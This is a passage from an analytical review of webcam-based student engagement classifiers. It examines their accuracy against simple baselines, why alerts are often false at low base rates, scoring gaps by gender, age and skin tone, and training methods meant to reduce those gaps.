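Developers can reply that engagement classifiers do not depend on expressions alone, and published comparisons support this. In the seminars that Goldberg and colleagues filmed, scores from a classifier using only facial expressions had a correlation of 0.44 with the raters' scores. A classifier using gaze and head position reached 0.61, and adding expressions did not raise that figure. Sümer and colleagues, also working in physical classrooms, compared features from a network trained to estimate head position with features from one trained to recognize emotions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the head-position features scored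 0.62 against 0.61 in Grade 8 and 0.71 against 0.60 in Grade 12. Whitehill and colleagues found that a sideways tilt of the head distinguished the highest engagement level from the rest better than any facial movement did.

So the objection to inferring emotion does not by itself discredit a score based mostly on where students look. But gaze and posture have a similar weakness, because one posture can go with several mental states. Whitehill and colleagues could not always tell from a still frame whether a student was looking at the bottom of the iPad or into her lap. *Context Matters* (Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes students in engineering lectures who drew on their tablets while seeming to take notes, and others who daydreamed while seeming to listen.

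The problem is probably worse at home, because the webcam shows neither the desk nor the screen, so a student who looks away may be taking notes on paper and one who looks steadily ahead may be watching a football match in another window. Developers can answer much of Barrett's argument by claiming only that the score estimates whether a student appears to be paying attention. But they then give up the claim that it reveals interest, confusion or understanding, which many teachers would most like to know about.

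### How well classifiers reproduce the labels

Even the narrower claim requires a classifier to match its raters, and several classifiers are barely more accurate than a program that ignores the video. The model that Thiering and colleagues trained on DAiSEE, before they tried to reduce its gender bias, was 54.9% accurate. Always answering "high" would have been right about 49% of the time. The model never assigned either of the two low levels to any of the clips used to check it, so it found no disengaged students.

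Thiering and colleagues also ran an earlier type of model that was 55% accurate on the four levels. Its accuracy rose to 93% when they merged "high" and "very high" into one category. But about 94% of all DAiSEE clips belong to the merged category, so a program that labeled every student as engaged would do about as well.

Fragkiadakis and colleagues achieved a similarly small gain in physical classrooms, with a mean absolute error of 0.283. Always predicting the average label from the training data gave an error of 0.312, so cameras, smartwatches and a neural network together reduced the error by about 9%. Smartwatch data alone did no better than predicting the average, and video alone reached 0.287. Most labels lay between 2 and 3, so there was little variation to predict, and an error below 0.3 is much less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tested on only nine students, and a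 different nine might have given a somewhat different result.

Other classifiers do better. Abedi and Khan's beat the majority baseline on DAiSEE by 18 percentage points. Scores from Whitehill and colleagues' program had a correlation of 0.50 with the average human rating of each frame, compared with 0.71 for an individual rater's scores. But the program put about 10% of the frames that raters had placed at the lowest level at the highest, while individual raters did so about 1% of the time. On students from a second university, the program's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.36.

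These figures come from fairly favourable conditions. Whitehill and colleagues discarded 28% of their frames because raters' labels differed by more than one level, but found that this made almost no difference to accuracy. They also removed frames in which the software could not find a face or a rater could not judge the picture, and a live class would contain many such frames.

Losses in labelling and in classification compound. Goldberg and colleagues' classifier correlated at 0.61 with the raters, and the raters correlated at 0.62 with students' reports of cognitive engagement. If the classifier picked up students' effort only by imitating the raters, its own correlation with those reports should be about

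0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 0.38

and the researchers measured 0.37. A perfect imitation of the raters would raise this to 0.62, a considerable improvement. It would raise the correlation with the knowledge test only to the raters' own 0.14. Better computer vision can close the gap between program and rater, but developers who want a score that tracks learning also need better labels. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers collect observers' ratings and students' self-reports together, so that each can serve as a check on the other.

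### General-purpose models

Models that accept both images and text draw on general knowledge and need no training on labelled engagement data. But the five that Goyal and colleagues tried on single DAiSEE frames reached a kappa of about 0.10 at best, and their answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question.

The researchers gave each model three versions of the prompt. The first listed the four levels, the second described the behaviour typical of each level, and the third asked the model to describe the student before giving a rating. LLaVA, an open model, rated 5% of the frames correctly with the first prompt and 39% with the third. Even when the wording stayed the same, GPT-4o gave the same answer in three repeated runs for only 68% of the images.

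Goyal and colleagues also examined how one model, CLIP, represents images internally. Its representations of frames showing the same student were similar regardless of engagement level. They apparently reflect the student's identity, the lighting and the background far more strongly than how attentive the student looks. That would explain why small changes in prompt wording, which barely affect what a human rater sees, could shift CLIP's answers from one engagement level to another.

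Two models reached a kappa of about 0.60 on pictures of whole physical classrooms, but this result also depended on the wording of the prompt. CLIP was 67% accurate on these pictures with its best prompt and only 14% accurate with another, while always giving the most common label would have been 54.5% accurate. Even the best result is weak evidence of how the models would perform in online classes, where no camera shows the whole group and students often raise a hand by clicking a button.

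These old models had no training for the task and saw only one frame per clip, so their results don't show the limit of what AI can do. Goyal and colleagues expect that even a modest amount of training on engagement data would close much of the gap, and they call for tests on full clips. A current model could do far better. But any test on DAiSEE would still compare it with the crowd's labels, so a high score would show that the model rates students' appearance as the crowd did.

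### Adding context or adapting to the student

Results are more encouraging when the classifier is given information that a teacher would also use. Abdelkawy and colleagues start from the fact that the meaning of an act depends on what the rest of the class is doing. For example, typing suggests engagement when everyone is taking notes, but it is a doubtful sign when everyone else is listening. They filmed three half-hour engineering lectures with 11 students and cut the recordings into 455 two-minute clips. Experts in psychology and education judged 400 of the clips engaged and 55 disengaged.

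The system uses an image-and-text model, adapted with 16 short examples of each action, to label each three-second segment of a student's video as one of 13 actions, such as writing, yawning or checking the time. It joins these labels into a timeline and gives it to a language model, along with what most classmates were doing at each moment. The language model then returns "engaged" or "disengaged".

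The main result is a weighted F1 of 88%. F1 combines the share of a program's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the weighted version averages the F1 scores for both categories in proportion to their size. Because most clips show engaged students, a program that called every student engaged would score about 82%. The figures for disengaged clips are more useful to a teacher. The system found 53% of these clips, and 52% of its "disengaged" flags were correct. Abedi and Khan's model found half as large a share of disengaged clips, though the tasks differ in setting, clip length and labels. The language model had also seen no examples of engaged and disengaged students.

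Classmates' actions contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Without them, the system found 62% of the disengaged clips, but only 44% of its flags were correct. Adding them reduced false flags but led the system to miss more disengaged students, and the F1 score for disengaged clips, which combines both measures, rose by only one point. Better recognition of students' acts would help more. When people labelled the acts by hand, the language model found 69% of disengaged clips, and 67% of its flags were correct. The remaining errors include the daydreamers and the students drawing on tablets, whose disengagement doesn't show up in a list of visible acts.

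An online classifier could also use the behaviour of the whole class as context. If twenty students look down at once, the teacher has probably set a written exercise, and a classifier that took this into account would not mark them all as distracted. Goldberg and colleagues raised their classifier's correlation with the raters from 0.61 to 0.71 by adding the behaviour of the student at the same desk. Students at home have no one at the same desk, so this gain would not carry over.

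Another approach adapts the classifier to each student. Sümer and colleagues took a classifier trained on other pupils, found the 60 separate seconds of a student's video on which it was least certain, and retrained it on human labels for those seconds. The labelling takes an expert a few minutes per student. Performance rose by an average of 0.084 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, a large gain for so little data. The gain fits Barrett's point that people differ in how they show what they feel. The method would suit online courses well, because the same students return every week.

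Even after the adaptation, the Grade 12 classifier missed most low engagement, the error that matters most for alerts. It identified 18.5% of the seconds that raters had labelled as low engagement, up from 10% before, and scored 43% of those seconds as high. Sümer and colleagues say their models failed to detect low engagement, and attribute this partly to having so few examples of it.

### Why many alerts are false

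When few students are disengaged, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct alerts. Suppose that 6% of clips show low engagement, as in DAiSEE, and that a detector flags 80% of those clips and 10% of the others. In 1,000 clips, it would correctly flag 48 of the 60 that show low engagement and wrongly flag 94 of the other 940. Of its 142 alerts, 48 would be correct, or about 34%.

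In general, if p is the share of clips with low engagement, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other clips that set off a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The imaginary detector finds disengaged clips much better than the real detectors above, and its overall accuracy is 89%. Yet two in every three of its alerts would be about a student who was following the lesson. In a 50-minute class with 30 students, scored every ten seconds, it would produce nearly 1,300 alerts, or more than one every three seconds. No teacher could act on that many alerts, so a designer would have to combine many clips before raising an alert, or set a stricter threshold.

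With a stricter threshold, a larger share of alerts are correct, but the detector misses more disengaged students. If it still detected 80% of low-engagement clips, it would have to raise false alarms on only about 5% of engaged clips for half its alerts to be correct. For 90% to be correct, that rate would have to fall below 0.6%. Abedi and Khan's model comes close, with false alarms on 0.8% of engaged clips, but it detects only 26% of disengaged ones.

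The share of correct alerts also depends on how often students in the class are disengaged. DAiSEE's 6% comes from people watching two short videos, and low engagement may be far more common in a long lecture late in the term. If 30% of clips showed low engagement, 77% of the same imaginary detector's alerts would be correct.

This happened with a real system that Abdelkawy and colleagues tested. In their original three lectures, 12% of clips were disengaged and 52% of the system's flags were correct. In a lecture from a different course, 35% of clips were disengaged and 84% of the flags were correct. The system found somewhat more of the disengaged clips in the new course (65% against 53%), but its false-alarm rate was 7% both times. Most of the improvement came from there being more disengaged clips to find. A school can therefore expect the share of correct flags that a developer reports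 only if its own students are disengaged about as often as those in the developer's test.

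## Which students are scored too high or too low

The clearest evidence of a group difference in engagement scores is for gender. A classifier trained on DAiSEE gave its top score to women nearly twice as often as to men. The evidence for other groups is thinner or less direct. The figures on skin tone come from programs that estimate emotion, and the main figures on age depend on nine students in physical classrooms. None of these studies scored students in a live online class.

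Most of them also report only the size of each group's errors. An average error of half a level could come from scores that are too high, too low or a mixture of both. It can show which students' scores are less reliable, but not whether a teacher would overrate or underrate those students.

### How group differences arise

A classifier can be less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. Training reduces error over all the clips together, so a group that supplies few clips has little influence on the model. The overall error rate then hides the difference between groups. If a classifier is off by 0.3 of a level for 95% of students and by 0.6 for the other 5%, its MAE is 0.315, barely higher than the 0.3 it would have if it were off by 0.3 for everyone.

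Real datasets are about this lopsided. Everyone in DAiSEE is Asian and aged 18 to 30. In the classroom recordings that Fragkiadakis and colleagues used, software classed about 95% of the 57 students as white. Ashwin and Biswas (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, point out that most educational datasets cover university students. A school may therefore buy a classifier for twelve-year-olds that was trained on adults.

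Raters can also introduce differences between groups of students. Booth and colleagues list implicit bias, past experience and differences between observer and student among the influences on observers' ratings. If raters tend to see quiet girls as attentive and quiet boys as bored, the classifier learns to do the same, and testing it against those raters' labels won't reveal the bias. Culture may matter too, since a lowered gaze can look respectful to one rater and bored to another. Okur, Aslan and colleagues, in *Role of Socio-Cultural Differences in Labeling Students' Affective States*, call it an open question whether raters need to share the students' social and cultural background. The answer affects how much labels cost and whether developers can get them.

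To teach a program to recognize confusion, Ashwin and Biswas used 500 images on which both raters agreed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but students whose confusion is hard to see would contribute few such images, so the program probably learns most from expressive faces.

Cameras and face-tracking software also capture some students better than others. Booth and colleagues cite research showing that facial-feature software worked less well on Black and female faces than on lighter and male ones. When the software misplaces the corners of a student's eyes, it calculates gaze and eye closure from the wrong positions.

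Features meant to describe engagement may also carry information about race or gender, Booth and colleagues note, and a model can use this as a shortcut. If raters gave women higher engagement labels, for example, a model could match the labels better by giving higher scores to students with long hair.

Finally, students differ in how they show attention. Booth and colleagues warn that measures of engagement in digital learning may not account for the gaze and interaction patterns of learners with attention-deficit disorders. A student who fidgets and looks around while following the lesson might get low scores even from a classifier with plenty of data and a clear view of her face, unless the raters knew how she pays attention.

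### Women and men in DAiSEE

Thiering and colleagues found that the most common label in DAiSEE was "very high" for women and "high" for men. They then trained a classifier on these labels without correcting for gender. On data not used in training, it labeled 43% of the women's samples and 23% of the men's "very high", and the rest "high". On the 0 to 3 scale, where "high" is 2 and "very high" is 3, the average score was 2.43 for women and 2.23 for men.

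Even a difference of a fifth of a level would show in a ranking. If a teacher compared one sample from a randomly chosen man with one from a randomly chosen woman, the scores would match 54% of the time. When they differed, the man's would be lower 72% of the time.

The model was trained on labels that were higher for women, so some difference is to be expected. But Thiering and colleagues also tested it on a balanced set of 168 samples, with equal numbers of men and women at each of the four levels, and averaged the results over ten draws. The model still scored the men lower on average, presumably because it had learned to treat something in the women's images as a sign of engagement.

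Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model fit this explanation. At the two upper levels, the model relied on slightly different regions for men and women. Thiering and colleagues suggest hairstyle, posture and facial structure as possible reasons, but the maps are too coarse to distinguish between them.

The model was also better at recognizing whichever level was more common for each gender. Its F1 score for "very high" was 0.50 for women and 0.28 for men, while its F1 score for "high" was 0.46 for women and 0.68 for men. If raters labeled about 50% of the women's samples and 40% of the men's "very high", the model recognized very roughly 46% of those samples from women and 22% of those from men. Men labeled "very high" were therefore the most likely to get a score below their label.

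### Biased raters or more engaged women?

The higher labels for women could come from biased raters, more attentive women or both. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with DAiSEE alone, because it contains only the videos, the raters' judgments of them and each student's gender. To find out whether raters were too generous to women, researchers would need evidence of engagement from another source, such as students' scores on a test about the educational video.

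The skew could also be due to chance, because DAiSEE has only 32 women, each of whom appears in about 86 clips. Clips of the same person are not independent evidence, so five women who happened to enjoy the videos could account for more than 400 "very high" labels. The skew may therefore not reflect anything about women in general or how raters see them.

The re-rating that Thiering and colleagues propose would show how much people agree, but new raters might agree with the old ones only because they share the same assumptions. A stronger test would hide the students' gender before rating, for instance by transferring their head and eye movements to identical animated figures. If the gap disappeared, the original raters had probably been responding to appearance. Students' own reports would be another check, though they have their own biases.

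The two explanations call for opposite responses from a teacher. If the raters were biased and men and women were equally engaged, the model overestimates women's engagement relative to men's. A teacher who relies on the scores is then less likely to help a woman who has stopped following the lesson, and asks men questions they don't need. A class made up mostly of men also appears less engaged than it is. In this case, the teacher should discount the difference between men's and women's scores.

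If the women really were more engaged, a teacher who discounted the difference in averages would overlook men who needed her attention.

Even in this second case, the model would treat some individuals unfairly. In the balanced test, it gave men lower scores than women with the same labels. If women are more engaged on average, using gender as a clue can improve a model's overall accuracy, much as an insurer can predict claims better by considering a driver's age. But a man who is following closely then gets a lower score because men are less engaged on average. A score that partly reflects gender doesn't help a teacher who wants to know how engaged a particular student is.

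### A gender gap without human raters

A gap can also appear when nobody rates the students. In *What's Fair is Fair*, Acosta, Henderson and colleagues studied children aged 10 and 11 who played a touchscreen game about sustainability at a museum exhibit. They used an eye tracker to measure the share of playing time each child spent looking at the game's science information, and labeled children above the median, about 3%, as highly attentive. They then trained models to predict this label from the child's facial expressions, posture or both.

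Their most accurate model used both and reached an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attentive child than to a randomly chosen inattentive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers compared girls with boys using ABROCA, a statistic based on the gap between the two groups' accuracy curves. The most accurate model had an ABROCA of 0.140, where 0 means that the model separates attentive from inattentive children equally well in both groups.

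The size of the gap depended heavily on the learning method. A decision tree using the same faces and postures had an ABROCA of 0.002, though its AUC was lower, at 0.72. Another type of model, using faces alone, had an ABROCA of 0.203. Chance may explain much of these differences, because the researchers had complete data for only 65 of the 116 children, and ABROCA is never negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. The study suggests that replacing human raters with an instrument does not guarantee equal accuracy, but it does not establish that such models usually favour either sex.

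About a third of the children in the full sample were Hispanic or Latino and about a fifth were Black. Acosta and colleagues recorded the children's race and ethnicity but tested only for differences by gender.

### Age and gender in physical classrooms

Fragkiadakis and colleagues scored attention from 1 to 5 and measured the gap in average error between the groups with the highest and lowest error. With video and smartwatch data combined, the gap was 0.015 between women and men and 0.126 between age groups. With video alone, the gaps were 0.022 and 0.147. Compared with the combined model's overall mean absolute error of 0.283, the gender gap is very small, but the age gap looks serious.

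The age gap is weak evidence because the researchers tested on only nine students, split into four age groups. The oldest group, aged 26 to 44, had just one student, who had the lowest error. The highest error was in one of the two middle groups, which had two and three students, so errors did not rise steadily with age. The gap of 0.126 therefore compares two or three people with one person, and it may reflect only how that person behaved on camera.

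The age gap also looks larger relative to the gender gap because there are four age groups and only two genders. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, and having more groups makes an unusually good or bad one more likely. Even if all groups were equally easy to score and equally large, random variation would make the average gap among four groups nearly twice the average gap between two.

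The small gender gap is also uncertain. It varied by about its own size when the researchers retrained the model from different random starting points, and only three of the nine students in the test were men. The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats men and women alike.

Software estimated the students' age, gender and ethnicity from their images, and nobody asked the students themselves. Some age groups were only a few years wide, so an estimate two years out could put a student in the wrong group. Fragkiadakis and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups because the software had classed all but about three of the 57 students (5 per cent) as white.

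A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate, and a program that gave everyone meaningless scores could have no gap at all. The model that used only smartwatch data had the smallest age gap, 0.096, and was also the least accurate.

### Skin tone, lighting and camera angle

The evidence on skin tone comes from programs that estimate emotion. In *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?*, Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested three of these programs on about 55,000 video frames of 69 students aged 11 to 18 working in classrooms, most of them in front of laptop cameras. The programs estimated valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal. The researchers grouped students by Fitzpatrick type, a scale of skin tone from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

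All three programs made larger errors with each step towards darker skin. The table compares the lightest and darkest skin tones on the scale. Calibration error, in the last two columns, is the gap between a program's stated confidence and how often it is right.

| Program | Valence error, type I | Valence error, type VI | Calibration error, type I | Calibration error, type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
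| EmoNet | 0.179 | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| HSEmotion | 0.211 | 0.262 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| iMotions (commercial) | 0.240 | 0.312 | 0.082 | 0.155 |

Valence errors were 24% to 30% larger for the darkest skin than for the lightest, and arousal errors followed the same pattern. Calibration error was roughly twice as large for the darkest skin, so the program's confidence figure, which is commonly shown to teachers as a safeguard, was less trustworthy for students with dark skin.

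Sadashiva and colleagues also compared pairs of images that differed in one condition. On average across the programs, lighting changed the estimates by 1.07 standard deviations and camera angle by 1.04, slightly more than skin tone did (0.92). Lower resolution changed them by 0.76. In an earlier study, *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* (2025), Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues from the same Vanderbilt University group found that all four factors significantly affected emotion estimates in three learning environments. They attribute the problem partly to training on adult faces in controlled settings.

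Lighting and camera quality matter in online classes because students supply their own rooms and equipment. A student with an old laptop and a window behind him may get less reliable scores than a classmate with a desk lamp and a good camera. If poorer students more often have dim rooms and cheap webcams, scores could differ between income groups even if skin tone had no effect.

These results do not transfer directly to engagement scores, because many engagement classifiers rely more on gaze and head position than on expression, and none of these studies measured whether gaze estimates worsen with darker skin. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models on the simpler task of recognizing what a person in a video is doing, and reports that accuracy varied little between demographic groups, with standard deviations below 2.3%.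 Google's Gemini was 83.7% accurate for people of skin types III and IV and 85.1% for types V and VI, while another model, Qwen, was less accurate for the darker group, at 75.4% against 79.3%. A classifier that uses visible acts such as writing or yawning might therefore be fairer by skin tone than one that reads emotion, though it would still have to interpret those acts.

*Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, a 2016 study by Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, offers more direct and more encouraging evidence on engagement. The researchers used inexpensive webcams to film 137 American eighth- and ninth-graders playing a physics game in a school computer lab. Trained observers in the room noted whether each student seemed engaged, bored, confused, frustrated or delighted. When the researchers tested whether their detectors generalized across gender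 and ethnicity, as judged by the researchers, accuracy fell by less than 4%.

Two limitations weaken this result. First, the software could not find a usable face in about a third of cases, and the accuracy figures cover only the rest. If it failed more often for some groups than for others, those figures would not reflect the difference. Second, the detectors were only modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.68 for the engagement detector.

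AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a whole group is scored too high or too low. If a program scored every Black student half a level too low, it could still rank all the engaged ones above the disengaged ones, and the AUC for that group would be 1. ABROCA has the same limitation. A classifier can therefore pass either test and still send a teacher far more alerts about one group than another.

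### Culture, disability, glasses and head coverings

The main studies don't show whether scores are too high or too low for several groups of students whom teachers regularly meet. DAiSEE records each student's gender but no other personal characteristic, so it can't be used to compare errors by race. The recordings that Fragkiadakis and colleagues used come with estimates of gender, age and ethnicity. Neither dataset identifies students who are autistic, have attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or another disability, or wear glasses or a head covering. Researchers would have to collect that information before they could measure scoring errors for these students.

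The way classifiers work suggests which students they may score wrongly. Abedi and Khan's program measures how far a student's eyes are closed, so a drooping eyelid might register as drowsiness. Any program that tracks the head and gaze could score students with tics or involuntary eye movements as distracted. Some autistic students look away from a speaker to concentrate, and most rating rules would lower their scores for it. These scores would all be too low, and the error would recur in every lesson because its cause is a lasting trait of the student.

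Booth and colleagues describe different gaze and interaction patterns in students with ADHD, which gives reason to expect scoring errors but doesn't measure them. The likely direction of the errors is also less obvious than for a student with a drooping eyelid. A restless student who is listening would probably score too low, while one who has learned to sit still and stare at the screen could score too high.

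Light from the screen can reflect off glasses and hide the eyes, and a veil over the lower face hides features that expression software needs. Hair and hands across the face cause errors on DAiSEE, so other coverings could plausibly cause them too. A scarf that leaves the whole face visible may make no difference, or it may cause errors if scarves were rare in the software's training data. A school has no good basis for assuming either without a test.

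The strongest evidence on culture is still Barrett and colleagues' general finding that facial expressions vary with culture and situation. It supports caution about using a classifier trained in one country on students in another, but it does not show which students would score too high.

Scores based on software logs avoid these visual problems, but their accuracy can still vary between groups of students. Ashwin and Biswas cite research in which programs that inferred students' emotions from logs performed differently for rural and urban students.

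### Missing demographic information

Much of the research could not detect a difference between groups even if there were one. *Systematic Insights and Trends in AI-Based Student Engagement Detection* (Radeef, Zaitouny and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies, 27 of them in virtual learning environments. Of the 39, 51% did not state the participants' age group, 31% concerned college students, and 18% were clearly about schools. The review repeatedly lists missing demographic details among the studies' limitations.

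Their own review left out studies that focused on a minority of students, such as those with special educational needs. Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but a developer who relied on it would learn nothing about how classifiers score disabled students.

The same neglect extends beyond education. *Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research from 2018 to 2022 on technology that uses sensors to track people's behaviour. Only 5% of the studies examined harms to users with sensitive attributes, and 90% of those considered only gender and age. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider characteristics such as disability, immigration status and being the first in one's family to attend college.

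They also tested an existing system that predicts teenagers' engagement without a webcam, from physical activity and indoor conditions such as temperature and noise. The system performed similarly across the identity groups they examined, but its accuracy differed significantly with room conditions such as temperature. A developer who checked only for demographic gaps would have missed this. The webcam results on lighting and angle suggest that the same could happen in online classes.

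### How a small shift changes who gets an alert

Small differences in average scores can cause large differences in alerts, because alerts depend on the low end of the distribution. If scores are normally distributed and a dashboard alerts the teacher to any student scoring more than one standard deviation below the mean, it will flag 15.9% of students.

Now suppose that two groups are equally engaged, but the classifier scores one of them too high or too low by b standard deviations, where b is positive for overestimation. With the threshold unchanged, the share of that group who get an alert is

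share flagged = Φ(−1 − b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows the result for a shift of 0.3, along with the result for a stricter threshold of two standard deviations below the mean.

| The group's scores are | Flagged at one standard deviation below | Flagged at two standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 too high | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Correct on average | 15.9% | 2.3% |
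| 0.3 too low | 24.2% | 4.5% |

If the classifier underestimates the engagement of 100 students by this much, the teacher gets about eight extra alerts. If it overestimates their engagement instead, she gets about six fewer, some of which would have been for students who needed help. In a class with both groups, the underestimated students are 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as the overestimated ones, even though the two groups are equally engaged.

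A shift of this size is realistic, because the uncorrected DAiSEE model's average scores for women and men were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the raters were biased, all of that difference is error. This model never gave a low score, so it would never have raised an alert, but a model with a similar gap that did give low scores would raise alerts about men much more often than about women.

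A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the disparity worse. With the cutoff at two standard deviations, the underestimated group is about four times as likely to be flagged as the overestimated one.

One group can receive more alerts than another even when the classifier gets both groups' average scores right. Poor lighting or weak face tracking may make one group's scores more erratic. If this widens the spread of their scores by a fifth, 20.2% of the scores fall below the original cutoff, and noise causes the additional alerts. A program may instead give unclear faces scores close to the average. If this narrows the group's spread by a fifth, only 10.6% are flagged, and students who have stopped following are more likely to go unnoticed. The larger errors that Sadashiva and colleagues found for darker skin could therefore cause either too many alerts or too few, and a developer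 would have to count the alerts for each group to find out which.

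## Can training remove the differences between groups?

Developers can change how a classifier learns so that it treats groups more alike. Thiering and colleagues tried this for gender on DAiSEE, and Fragkiadakis and colleagues tried it for gender and age in physical classrooms. Neither attempt shows that the method works on new students. In the DAiSEE study, men's and women's scores became much more alike, but with further training the classifier became slightly less accurate than a program that does not use the video. In the classroom study, the differences in error shrank for the students used during development but grew for new students.

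The two methods also have different goals. One is designed to make the distribution of scores the same for men and women, while the other is designed to make the average error the same. These goals conflict if the labels are biased or if one group really is more engaged.

### Separating engagement from gender

Thiering and colleagues wanted their classifier to ignore whatever in an image reveals a student's gender. They used a network with a shared part, which turns an image into features, and two branches, which use those features to predict engagement and gender. Each branch gives every feature a weight. If both branches put large weights on the same features, the engagement score probably depends partly on gender, so the researchers penalized the overlap between the two sets of weights, θ:

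overlap = ‖θ_engagement · θ_gender‖₁ / (‖θ_engagement‖₂ × ‖θ_gender‖₂)

The top line multiplies the two sets of weights together and adds up the absolute values of the results. The bottom line divides by the size of each set, so the network can't reduce the penalty simply by shrinking all its weights. Training then minimizes

total loss = engagement loss + λ × overlap

The engagement loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, and λ sets how much the overlap counts.

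For example, suppose there are only two features, hair length and gaze. The gender branch uses only hair length, with weights (1, 0), while the engagement branch has weights (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If training moves the engagement weights to (0, 1), the overlap is 0 and the score depends only on gaze.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced the penalty in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* for programs that find faces in pictures. A common alternative, adversarial training, is meant to remove every feature that reveals a person's group. Yang and colleagues object that some of these features are useful. Glasses, for instance, are a clue to age but also help a program find a face. Penalizing overlap discourages the use of such features without forbidding it. In their tests, the penalty reduced differences in detection rates between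 groups by 10% in a small model and 14% in a larger one, with almost no change in the overall detection rate.

Thiering and colleagues first trained the gender branch of their network on DAiSEE, but it was only about 60% accurate on clips not used in training. Since 71% of DAiSEE's participants are men, labeling every clip "man" would probably have been more accurate. Penalizing overlap with such a poor gender classifier did little to reduce the bias. They therefore trained the gender branch on a separate collection of more than 38,000 photographs, which raised its accuracy on the same DAiSEE clips to 81%. They then froze its weights, attached a new engagement branch and trained that branch on DAiSEE with the penalty. With this approach, a developer could correct for age or another characteristic without labeling DAiSEE for it.

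Even when the overlap is zero, the engagement score can depend on gender, because features can be correlated. If the gender branch uses hair length and the engagement branch uses jaw shape, their weights do not overlap, but the engagement score still differs between men and women. The developer has to check the scores directly for gender differences.

### What the correction did to the scores

Thiering and colleagues compared the share of men's clips at each of the four levels with the share of women's. The correlation between the two distributions rose from 0.897 without the penalty to 0.999 with it. The scores also became more similar on the balanced test set.

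The researchers also compared F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the model makes no mistakes and 0 if it finds none of the clips. It is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.25 give an F1 of 0.33.

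| F1 score by labelled level | Men, uncorrected | Men, corrected | Women, uncorrected | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Very high | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

At the "very high" engagement level, the difference between men and women shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. More than nine-tenths of that change came because the model got worse at recognizing highly engaged women, while it hardly improved for men. The corrected model found a few clips labelled "low", where the uncorrected one had found none, but too few to be useful to a teacher.

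The correction also reduced accuracy. The corrected model matched 54.5% of the labels at first, close to the uncorrected model's 54.9%, but only 48% after further training. Always answering "high" would have matched 49%. Thiering and colleagues do not say at which point they measured the correlation of 0.999, so the more equal scores may have come with almost no loss of accuracy, or with a loss large enough to make the model no better than always answering "high".

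Thiering and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the lower F1 and accuracy. If raters gave women labels that were too high, a fairer model should disagree with those labels, so both figures should fall. But they would also fall if women really were more engaged, or if the penalty had damaged the model. The researchers call the accuracy results inconclusive and want to test both models on other data.

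### A correlation near 1 can hide a large difference

The uncorrected model's correlation of 0.897 sounds close to perfect, but the model was far from treating men and women alike. From "very low" to "very high", its scores were distributed as follows:

men: (0, 0, 0.77, 0.23)

women: (0, 0, 0.57, 0.43)

Women got the top score 20 percentage points more often than men. The correlation is still high, largely because the model never gave anyone either of the two lowest scores, and the matching zeros for women and men raise the correlation.

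Correlation also measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and this does not require them to be equal. Suppose another classifier's scores were distributed like this:

men: (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30)

women: (0.175, 0.225, 0.325, 0.275)

Each of the women's shares is half as far from 0.25 as the corresponding share for men, so the correlation is 1. But a dashboard that flagged the two lowest levels would flag 40% of the women's clips and 30% of the men's.

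A better measure is the share of one group's scores that would have to change for the distributions to match. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions at the four levels. It is 0.20 for the uncorrected DAiSEE model and 0.10 for the imaginary classifier, and it is 0 only when the distributions are identical.

Despite the poor measure, the correction probably made men's and women's scores much more alike. If the corrected model still gave nearly all clips one of the top two levels, a correlation of 0.999 would imply a difference of only two or three percentage points. But equal distributions are easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A program that rated everyone "high" would give men and women identical distributions, with a correlation of 1, and would have been slightly more accurate than the corrected model at the end of training.

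### Penalizing unequal errors

Fragkiadakis and colleagues left the distribution of scores alone and penalized differences in error. Their method first calculates the mean absolute error for each student, then averages these errors within each group, so that a student with more footage doesn't count for more. The penalty is the error gap, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest average error:

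error gap = max(MAE_g) − min(MAE_g)

where MAE_g is the average error for group g. Training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + λ × error gap

The prediction loss is the average squared difference between score and label, with extra weight on rare attention levels. If the average error is 0.25 for women and 0.35 for men, the gap is 0.10. With λ at 0.7, the penalty adds 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 to the loss.

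The researchers trained one model to reduce the gender gap and another to reduce the age gap. They switched on the penalty after two passes through the training data, once each model had learned something about attention. At each step, the gender model compared two men with two women, and the age model compared one student from each of four age groups, using eight ten-second stretches per student.

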